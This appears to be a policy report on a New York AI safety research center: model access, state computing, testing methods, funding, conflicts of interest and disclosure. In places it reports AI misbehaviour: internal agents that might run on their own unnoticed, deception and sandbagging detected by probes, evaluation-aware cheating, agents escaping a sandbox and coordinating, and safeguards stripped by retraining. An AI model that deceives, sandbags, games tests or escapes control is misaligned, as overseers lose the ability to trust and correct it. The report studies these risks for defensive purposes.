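Developers use their most advanced models themselves for weeks or months before any release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Results from early testing can take as long to reach the public. METR (2026) recorded on September 23 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but did not publish this until November 9.

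Some models may never be released. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do that, customer access will cover a shrinking share of frontier models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

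METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest outside look at internal models so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale. It also concluded that they couldn't yet make such an operation hard to shut down, but expected that to become substantially easier within months.

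All four companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require frontier developers to accept outside testing and evaluators working inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training, so a bad test result could stop a project.

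David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage. Compulsory testing could favor large developers because the cost isn't lower for smaller companies. If testing a model cost $20 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. The largest developers would also have the most influence over what counts as passing.

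The cost problem looks fixable. A law could exempt small developers, as most provisions of New York's law do, or pay for the tests with public money. A publicly funded center might even help smaller companies, which can't easily attract a team like METR's. Developers' influence over the testers is a more serious problem. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed the February exercise. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, so that part of Amodei's plan could make capture less likely.

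Even if developers were required to grant access, testers would still be unsure what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor can check that a company ran its tests properly, but that is not very reassuring if the model has learned to do well on them. Universities could contribute a lot to developing better methods, and they can develop many of them on public models before asking to use them on private ones.

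### Whether any developer has agreed to work with the center

The center has no publicly known agreement with a developer. Binghamton University's FAQ mentions working with industry but doesn't name any companies or refer to model access.

The center could still gain access as a hired auditor. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety commitments, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish. The center is due to start work only around that December deadline, so the first of these jobs will probably go to established evaluators.

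Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organizations in October, but it named only Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how to assess frontier models, own no shares in the company and don't depend on it. The center would need to ask its members about their shareholdings and consulting work, especially now that anyone can buy Anthropic's stock. Expertise may be harder to demonstrate, since the center has not yet published a test of any model. A few good studies of released models would help, and the center could then ask for limited access, such as ten days with one unreleased model for a handful of named researchers at a single site.

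## Studying downloadable models on the state's computers

Some developers publish their models' weights, and the center can study those models without negotiating with anyone. Once it has a copy, it can look inside the model, retrain it and test it as often as it likes. The license may restrict some uses, but the developer can't close the center's account or change the model halfway through a test. The main drawbacks are that the best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, and that they need large computers.

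### Repeating a test, or running it a million times

A researcher who saves the model's weights, its instructions and the random numbers it uses to choose words can rerun a test years later and get nearly the same result. Small differences usually come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Occasionally that changes which word the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Different processors often add in different orders, so the center should record which ones it used.

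Large tests also become cheap. Suppose the center asks a downloadable chatbot about nerve agents a million times and gets answers of 500 tokens each. If eight of New York's newest processors together produced 5,000 tokens a second, this would take about 28 hours and cost $222 at the internal price of $1 per processor-hour. If the model refused every time and the requests were independent, the highest plausible failure rate would be about three in a million. The real limit would be higher because a million requests from one team wouldn't be independent. The center would also need a reliable way to grade the answers. The questions would stay on the state's computers, so no developer could train on them.

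### Empire AI's processors, and what fits on them

The center will use Empire AI's machines at the University at Buffalo. It isn't a data center itself, as Binghamton University notes in its FAQ. The Empire AI consortium has ten members: SUNY, the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the University of Rochester, Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), Mount Sinai's medical school and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute.

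Empire AI has two systems in service. Alpha started in October 2024. Beta, which cost $40 million, came fully online in August 2026, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Both run AI models on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. The GPU counts in the table below come from Columbia University's *Empire AI*. That page lists 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory for Nvidia's H200 GPU, which looks like a mistake, so the table uses Nvidia's figure.

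| GPU | Number | Memory each | Total memory | GPUs needed to hold 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Alpha) | 144 | 80 GB | 11,520 GB | 13 |
| H200 (Alpha) | 48 | 141 GB | 6,768 GB | 8 |
| B200 (Beta) | 288 | 180 GB | 51,840 GB | 6 |

The last column is roughly what a very large downloadable model needs. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take about 1,000 GB. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and eight B200s would leave more room for that than six. With eight per copy, Beta could run 36 copies at once.

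Retraining needs much more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps a high-precision copy of each weight and a record of how the weight has been changing. For a trillion parameters that is 16,000 GB, or 89 B200s, not counting working memory. That many GPUs would take up more than one of Beta's four 72-GPU racks, so a single experiment could tie up half the machine. Methods that need less memory freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones, and might fit on eight or ten GPUs. But a safeguard that withstands this lighter training may still fail when all the weights are retrained.

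Officials broke ground on November 19 on the building for a third system, Gamma. University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026) reports that it should be operational in late summer 2028. In August, SUNY expected the building to be complete by the end of 2027. The center should plan at least its first year and a half around Alpha and Beta.

### Getting time on the machines

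Empire AI allocates computing in service units. An hour on an Alpha GPU uses one unit, and an hour on a Beta GPU uses two. *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (Harrison, 2025) puts the two systems' combined capacity at about 6.3 million units a year, or 700,000 for each institutional allocation. An institution with 35 projects could give each one about 20,000 units, enough to run a trillion-parameter model on eight B200s for 52 days.

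At Columbia, however, a new project can initially request only 2,000 units, which would last about five days. Applicants there must hold a full-time post that allows them to lead research. RIT's *FAQ* says that only projects the university has approved after a call for proposals get access. This process could be a nuisance for a tester who wants to examine a new model in the week it appears, though it is reasonable for a three-year study of proteins. A project that runs out of units can continue only at low priority, and other users' jobs can interrupt it.

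New York hasn't announced how much computing time the center will get. A standing allocation would avoid most of these delays. The center could also rent GPUs for urgent work. Harrison's estimate of Amazon's prices implies about $4 an hour for an H100, so two machines with eight H100s each would cost about $11,000 a week.

Agents are also harder to test safely on shared computers. Alpha and Beta share login computers and file storage, according to Empire AI's *Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)*, and hundreds of researchers work on them. An agent that escaped from a hacking exercise there might reach other people's files. The center would need an isolated part of the system before it tried anything like OpenAI's July test. It would also have to remove personal information from any real conversations it studied because, according to Columbia, Empire AI is not yet certified to hold such data.

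### Does the center have the most computing power outside the private sector?

At the launch, Hochul said the center's scientists would "harness the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector", as Hell Gate reported. But much more powerful computers exist outside the private sector.

The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, ranked Beta 236th in June, with a measured speed of 7.51 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). El Capitan, at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 1,809 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That is about 240 times Beta's speed. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that US national laboratories held second to fourth place in the November ranking, behind a machine at China's National Supercomputing Center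 in Shenzhen.

The ranking somewhat understates Beta's speed for AI, because it measures the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use in simulations, while AI mostly uses lower precision. But El Capitan has more than 40,000 processors that can also run AI. It would still be about 50 times as fast as all of Empire AI, by the manufacturers' peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic.

In August the state made a narrower version of the claim, that Beta is the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The obvious rival is Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin. *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), from the university's computing center, TACC, reported in July that Horizon had 4,000 operational GPUs of the same generation as Beta's, almost 14 times as many as Beta has. Researchers in general did not yet have access to them, so the state's claim may have been true in August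 of machines already open to users. It seems unlikely to stay true for long. The center's members might benefit from Horizon anyway, because it is a national facility.

The center can study an existing model on a smaller computer than it would need to build a competing one. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, Beta would take about 11 years to perform the 10^26 operations at which New York's law starts to apply.

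### Looking for deception in a model's internal activity

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record them and look for patterns that accompany a particular kind of behavior. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

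Researchers find the weights *w* by giving a computer examples of both kinds of behavior, such as honest and dishonest answers. The computer calculates the weights that best separate them, and the researchers then test the probe on new cases.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3, a downloadable Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They trained the probe on simple examples, including answers the model gave when told to be honest or dishonest. Then they tried the probe in more realistic settings, such as one where the model played a stock trader who concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety test. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

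This is impressive for such a simple formula, though the researchers did not consider it reliable enough to be a robust defense. False alarms would again be a problem if deception is rare. The probe might also be reacting to the subject of deception rather than to an intention to deceive, in which case it could wrongly flag a model that is summarizing a fraud trial.

Researchers can test whether a pattern matters by changing it and seeing whether the model's behavior changes too. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this for evaluation awareness in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a downloadable Nvidia model with 49 billion parameters to behave differently, but harmlessly, in tests. When the model took a task to be an evaluation, it added optional labels called type hints to its Python code. It also learned to treat a certain cue as a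 sure sign of a test.

The researchers then adjusted the retrained model's activations in a direction they had worked out from the original model, before the extra training. With this adjustment, the model wrote code as it would for a customer, even when the cue was present. Using the original model was a good precaution, because testers won't know in advance what a new model does differently when it recognizes a test.

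The center could do the same with cheating scenarios on a downloadable model. If cheating rose from 2% to 20% once the researchers had suppressed the signs of evaluation awareness, the 2% figure was probably too low. However, changing a model's activations can also make it perform worse in general, so the researchers should make random changes of the same size for comparison. A habit that researchers planted may also be easier to suppress than one that arose by itself.

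### Whether safeguards survive retraining

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so refusals that work well in a chatbot may offer little protection once the weights are public. Developers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to remove, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on such text. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards added after training. They did no worse on unrelated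 subjects, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

The result is more encouraging than AISI's finding that filtering in specialized biological models might not survive further training. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different models and different knowledge. It is unclear whether the result holds for a model more than a hundred times as large, which might work out some of the missing material from the chemistry and biology left in.

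The center could repeat the experiment on the state's computers. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. Training one would take about 2.3 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 6,300 hours of B200 time at 40% of peak speed. That is about 12,700 service units, which is within an average project's yearly share. Training a trillion-parameter model would exceed that share, so for the largest models the center would have to study safeguards that developers had already built.

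The center should also try to break each safeguard in many ways. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two safeguards that had looked durable in their creators' tests. Small changes to the retraining, sometimes as minor as a different random starting point, could defeat them. The more thoroughly the center tries and fails to break a safeguard, therefore, the stronger the evidence that the safeguard is durable. Whenever the center succeeds, it will have made a model more dangerous than the one it downloaded, and it would have to store the modified model securely or delete it.

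### What a mathematical proof can cover

Wing, one of the interim co-directors, explained in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) why formal verification, one of the center's recruiting fields, is harder for AI than for ordinary software. For an ordinary program, the statement to prove is

*M* ⊨ *P*

which means that the program *M* has the property *P*. If *M* sorts lists, for instance, *P* could be that the output contains the same items as the input, in alphabetical order. A proof covers every possible list, including ones that nobody has ever typed in.

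For a trained model, Wing adds the data, *D*:

*D*, *M* ⊨ *P*

The claim is now that the model has property *P* for inputs from a certain source. *P* may also be probabilistic, such as refusing at least 99.9% of harmful requests. Whether the model meets that threshold depends on which requests people send, and nobody can know next year's requests in advance. The center could assume that they will resemble last year's, but then the proof applies only while they do. It could instead require *P* to hold for every possible input, but for a large model that is usually false or too hard to prove.

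Proofs work for small, precise claims. Suppose a filter takes two measurements of a message, *a* and *b*, and blocks the message if 3*a* + 2*b* − 1 is above zero. A message with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4 scores 1.3, so the filter blocks it. If someone edits the message and each measurement moves by at most 0.1, the score can drop by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, to 0.8. That is still above zero, which proves that the filter blocks every such version, even though there are infinitely many possible pairs of measurements.

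A neural network does many steps like this in a row, and researchers can track the possible range of each number from one layer to the next. The ranges tend to widen, and in a large language model they usually become too wide to be useful. A more basic weakness of the example is that rewording a question about nerve agents might move the measurements by far more than 0.1 without changing its meaning.

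The software around a model is a better target for proof because it is ordinary code. Morrisett's example of the center's work was keeping agents inside their sandboxes, and there is a good precedent for proofs about such software. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing the tools it needed.

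AI is greatly reducing the need for that kind of labor. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people can trust the proofs without reading them. By 2026 AI systems were writing much longer proofs of this kind for research mathematics. If they can do the same for software, proofs about sandboxes and filters may soon take far less than 20 person-years.

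But people still have to decide what to prove. At the Olympiad, people had to translate the problems into formal language before AlphaProof could start. Those problems had exact statements, but there is no agreed formula for "this model won't help a terrorist". Even for a sandbox, it is easy to pick the wrong property. Suppose OpenAI had proved before its July test that no agent could reach an outside computer. If the proof had described the real system correctly, it would have ruled out the attack on Hugging Face, but not the message board on which 1,200 agents coordinated, because they could have exchanged messages without leaving OpenAI's system. Someone would have had to think of that danger and write it into the specification.

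### How far the results apply to closed models

Methods carry over from one model to another better than the numbers they produce. A probe built for Llama won't work on Claude, because the two models' activations don't correspond. But the procedure for building the probe should work on any model of a similar kind, if the developer lets the center run it or runs it on the center's behalf.

Findings about behavior are harder to apply from one model to another. When peralice told two successive versions of Claude Fable that they were taking part in a benchmark, only the newer version cheated much less than it did without being told. A downloadable model from another company, trained differently and several months behind, could easily differ more from a frontier model than those two versions did from each other.

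The center can reduce this uncertainty by running the same experiment on many models and looking for a trend. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights LLMs*, used probes on 15 downloadable models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their measure of evaluation awareness rose fairly steadily with size. If the trend continues, the largest closed models should be better at recognizing tests than any model in the study, which fits what OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2 Astra. But the trend may not hold for models many times larger, and developers' training methods have changed a good deal since the models in the study came out.

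Some questions are about downloadable models themselves. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't take them back, and people can run it without the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a closed product. If downloadable models stay only months behind closed ones, abilities that Anthropic or OpenAI now restrict may soon be available to anyone with a few suitable processors. The center could estimate how soon by giving each new downloadable model the same hacking and biology tests already given to closed ones.

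## Who pays, who decides and how results reach the public

Even when the center can run an experiment without a developer's permission, its independence depends on who pays for the work and who decides whether to publish the result. New York calls the center independent, which could mean independent of the developers whose models it tests, of the state that set it up, or of the donors and universities that supply its money and staff. So far it looks fairly independent of developers. It depends more on the state, and quite heavily on one donor.

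### The gift and the state's money

The $30 million gift pays for the center's leaders, faculty researchers and research activities, according to Binghamton University's FAQ. The $25 million is for a building and equipment.

The FAQ gives no period over which the center will spend the gift. Spread over five years, it would come to $6 million a year. If a full-time researcher costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, that would pay for 24 researchers and nothing else. The 80 members' universities will presumably keep paying most of their salaries, which would make the gift last longer.

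By November the state was also helping with running costs. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* mentions this support alongside capital funding, but gives no amount. A second source of running money would help the center's independence, because a center funded by one gift has to please the donor when the gift runs out.

The source of the $25 million is harder to trace. In January SUNY described it as its own investment. In March the university's FAQ still called the money "proposed", and the university expected it to come from the governor and the legislature. That was reasonable, because the state did not settle its budget until late May.

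The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) shows that the final budget added $100 million for SUNY research facilities to the governor's plan, but it doesn't mention the center. The budget may still include the center's $25 million, because the report itemizes changes to the governor's proposal and wouldn't show money that was already there. The money could also come from the $100 million or the previous year's budget, since SUNY (2026) welcomed capital for research facilities "for a second year in a row". Coverage of the launch treats the $25 million as settled, so the state has probably secured the money.

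The $25 million may not be enough for a permanent building. The *State University of New York 2025/2026 Capital Program Plan*, with figures from July 2025, lists an "AI Institute" project at Binghamton at an estimated $50 million, including $35 million for construction in the 2027–28 fiscal year. The plan predates the center, and the project may be a different one. But if a building for AI research costs close to that much, the $25 million would cover about half.

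### What the state could influence

A university that wants the governor to fund a building has a reason not to embarrass the governor. The capital money already came with one condition, that Binghamton align its branding with SUNY's name and logo. That condition is harmless, but it shows that the state can attach terms to its money. The governor also appoints 15 of SUNY's 18 trustees, with the consent of the State Senate.

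This kind of pressure would probably affect the choice of tests more than the results. Suppose a state agency uses a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment benefits, and a researcher wants to measure how often it gets them wrong. The test would fit the center's purpose, since Hochul stressed public-sector uses of AI in January. But a bad result would embarrass the agency, so the center might never run the test. The center might also hesitate to report that the safety frameworks required by the RAISE Act give the public very little information, because Hochul signed that law.

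The network of campuses gives some protection. Professors at Columbia and Cornell don't work for the state, and Binghamton can't easily dismiss a tenured professor over an unwelcome paper.

Their universities do depend on federal money, though. In March 2025 the Trump administration canceled about $400 million in federal grants and contracts with Columbia, in a dispute over antisemitism on campus. The administration also opposes state AI laws, and after that cancellation Columbia might be nervous about a project the White House disliked.

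### A donor who also oversees the computers

Secunda led the gift that helps pay the center's researchers and also chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium that supplies their computing power. Empire AI's *Governance* lists Wing as Columbia's representative on the same board. If Wing still has that seat, a co-director of the center will be asking for computing time from an organization that Wing helps govern.

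This gives no developer any influence, and Secunda can't decide much alone, so it is less alarming than it sounds. According to Empire AI, the board has 14 voting members, and the governor and the legislature set its size and composition. Nine of the 14 members on the published list come from member universities.

A more likely problem is that the center gets an unfair share of computing time. If it got as much as a whole university, biologists in Rochester might reasonably ask whether its friends on the board had helped. Secunda and Wing could address this by leaving the room when the board discusses the center.

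Two other board members have closer ties to industry. Kim Hazelwood has held leadership roles at Meta and Intel, and Howard Morgan chairs B Capital, a venture capital firm. Their experience is useful to a consortium that buys supercomputers. But Empire AI's board does not need to see unpublished results on, say, a Meta model, and the center should not share such results with the board.

Secunda's company, Bloomberg LP, is not a frontier developer. It trained a language model for finance in 2023, using hundreds of times less computing power than New York's threshold. Less is known about the other donors, because SUNY credited "a group of donors led by" Secunda in its announcement but didn't name the rest. If one of them owned a large stake in Anthropic, readers of a favorable report on Claude would want to know.

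### The AI Alliance's campaign against the RAISE Act

Some of the universities around the center belong to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open development of AI and campaigned against New York's AI law. IBM and Meta led its launch in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (2023), which was one of them. Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023) also names Cornell and New York University (NYU) as members. Datanami's *The IBM Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) lists the Simons Foundation, which helps fund Empire AI, as a member.

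In June 2025 the Alliance wrote to New York lawmakers that the RAISE Act was "unworkable". On November 23, about a month before Hochul signed the bill, it began running advertisements claiming that the law would "stifle job growth". The advertisements cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and could have reached more than two million people, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), a report for The Verge. The Alliance's members at the time included Cornell, NYU and Meta, a company the law was meant to regulate.

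Field asked the universities whether they knew they had become part of an advertising campaign. Cornell and NYU did not respond. The article's headline, that universities "were part of the push" against the bill, is true only in a weak sense. A university can join a large alliance to share datasets and never hear about the alliance's ads, and Field doesn't report that either university approved or paid for them.

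| Institution | Known membership of the AI Alliance | Connection with the center |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell | Founding member; still a member when the ads ran | Morrisett, a co-director, is dean of Cornell Tech; Cornell belongs to Empire AI |
| NYU | Founding member; still a member when the ads ran | Belongs to Empire AI |
| Rensselaer | Founding member | Belongs to Empire AI |
| Simons Foundation | Founding member | Helps to fund Empire AI and has an observer on its board |
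| Stony Brook | Joined in July 2026 | Part of SUNY, like Binghamton |

Morrisett is the clearest link between the center and the universities Field named, but Field's report doesn't connect Morrisett with the ads. Researchers from NYU and Rensselaer may well be among the center's 80 members. It would be unfair to distrust a Cornell cryptographer because of an ad that Cornell may not have known about.

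Stony Brook is the oddest case because it joined after the campaign. Stony Brook University (2026) announced that it would take part in the Alliance's Project Tapestry, which is meant to help institutions around the world develop frontier models together. If the project succeeds, Stony Brook will have helped build a frontier model that another SUNY campus might test. Stony Brook's researchers should not take part in that test.

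### Conflicts of interest and free use of models

The center may have rules for such cases, but the university's FAQ doesn't mention any. It also doesn't mention a board for the center or a limit on industry money, although the university expects the center to work with companies.

Individual researchers already have some obligations. State ethics law covers SUNY's employees, and federal rules require researchers with public health grants to tell their universities about related financial interests above $5,000. But each university judges its own staff, and researchers at the center might never learn what their colleagues had disclosed.

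A shared rule would be better for a tester. Anyone who owned shares in a developer, or had recently taken consulting fees from it, could stay off tests of that developer's models. They should also stay off tests of its rivals' models, because a bad report on Gemini might raise Anthropic's share price. The center could publish the names and declared interests of everyone who took part in each test.

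The center would find it harder to decide whether to accept free use of a developer's models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used roughly $400,000 worth. If the center had $6 million a year, paying for that much use would take almost 7% of its annual budget. Paying would make the center more independent of the developer. If it can't afford to, it could accept the free use and publish the amount, provided the developer couldn't cut it off partway through an investigation.

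### Four ways to report a result

The table compares the main ways the center could report its findings. It could also combine them.

| Route | Speed | Detail | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Days as a preprint, months with peer review | High | Other researchers can check the method |
| Report to DIGIT | Quick for officials, slow for everyone else | High for officials, low for the public | The public has to rely on the state |
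| Public scorecard | Days or weeks | Low | Easy to understand, but a single grade can hide a lot of uncertainty |
| Private notice to the developer, then publication | Delayed by weeks or months | High, if the developer can't cut it | Depends on what the developer may change |

The center will probably publish many papers, as universities usually do. Researchers can post a preprint, a paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, online the day they finish it. A big machine learning conference takes about four months to accept or reject a paper, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

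Surprising results also do more to advance academic careers. A finding that a model almost never cheated in 2,000 attempts to make it cheat would be useful to the public, but a doctoral student might not want to spend a year on it.

The center could give DIGIT details that aren't safe to publish. But if it sent a finding only to DIGIT in February 2027, voters might not hear of it until DIGIT's annual report eleven months later, which might describe it in one sentence without naming the developer.

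A scorecard would reach many more people than a paper. The center could publish a one-page scorecard that gives the score, its range and the number of runs, and links to the full method. This seems the best default for a model that anyone can buy access to.

### What a developer may read, cut or block

Developers usually attach conditions when they grant access. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could cut most non-public information, and it limited direct quotations. METR published these conditions, so readers at least know what kind of material might be missing.

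A company's cuts can still remove a lot from a report. Anthropic cut parts of the November assessment of its research, so readers can see METR's conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Access can also delay publication. METR's judgment of Claude Mythos 5.2 took 47 days to reach the public.

A right to block a whole report would be worse than a right to cut parts of it. The companies in METR's review of internal models had something close to a right to block, since they could have withdrawn from the review without any announcement.

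Suppose the center writes ten reports, six favorable and four unfavorable, and developers block three of the unfavorable ones. The public sees seven reports, six of them favorable. Even though each of the seven is accurate, readers could conclude that 86% of the models did well when the real figure is 60%.

The center could guard against this by announcing each test when it begins, as medical researchers register clinical trials. If a result never appeared, outsiders could ask why. For an unreleased model, the announcement could use a code name until the release.

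It would also help to define valid reasons for a developer to request changes. A developer should be able to correct a wrong version number or remove a trade secret, but not remove a failure rate because customers might misunderstand it. The center could set a deadline for these requests, such as ten business days, and publish how many it accepted.

### Warning the developer first

Sometimes the center should warn a developer even when no agreement requires it. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to give nerve agent instructions, publishing it immediately would help anyone who wanted them. Computer security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Two weeks might be a better starting point for chatbots, since the developer may be able to add a filter within days and could replace the whole model within three months.

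The developer might block the examples it receives without fixing the underlying weakness. To check, the center could hold some examples back. If it found 40 wordings that worked, it could send the developer 20 and try all 40 again after the fix. If the 20 it had sent now failed but 15 of the other 20 still worked, the developer would mostly have blocked the wordings it had seen.

Private notice is much less useful for a downloadable model, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. It could still help the developer with its next model. Before publishing, the center would have to weigh the value of warning users against the risk of helping attackers, and waiting two weeks wouldn't change that tradeoff much.

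### What the public could request

Binghamton is a state university, so anyone can request its records under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The university then has five business days to provide the records, deny the request, or acknowledge it and estimate when it will decide. If the center didn't publish an unfavorable result, a journalist could request it.

The law doesn't generally apply to private universities such as Columbia. But it covers information that others hold or produce for a state agency, so a Columbia professor's results from one of the center's tests might be covered. The center should decide where to keep its records before a dispute arises, and it shouldn't choose a private campus just to avoid records requests.

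The university could withhold a developer's trade secrets, or commercial information whose release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. It could also withhold internal drafts, but not the statistics and factual data in them. A requester might therefore get test scores before the center's researchers had agreed on how to interpret them.

One exemption covers examination questions that are still in use. It was presumably meant for tests of human candidates, but the center could try to use it to keep a benchmark private.

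A promise of confidentiality doesn't create an exemption by itself. Developers' lawyers will know that, so for the most sensitive material, a developer might insist that the center's researchers read it on the company's computers and take away only their notes. That would reduce the risk of disclosure but make the work harder for others to check.

### Findings too dangerous to print in full

The records law also exempts material that could endanger someone's life or safety, so the center wouldn't have to release a working recipe for a nerve agent. It could still publish details such as the model's version, the number of attempts, the number of dangerous answers and the testers' skills. Only the developer and the relevant authorities would receive the prompt that worked and the model's answer.

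Readers would then have to trust that the secret part exists. The center could give them some assurance by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one letter of the file would change the hash. If the center released the file in 2030, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the file had not changed since the hash was published.

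Because the hash wouldn't show that the recipe worked, the center could ask two or three chemists from outside the network to read the whole exchange in a secure room and publish whether they agreed with the center's assessment.
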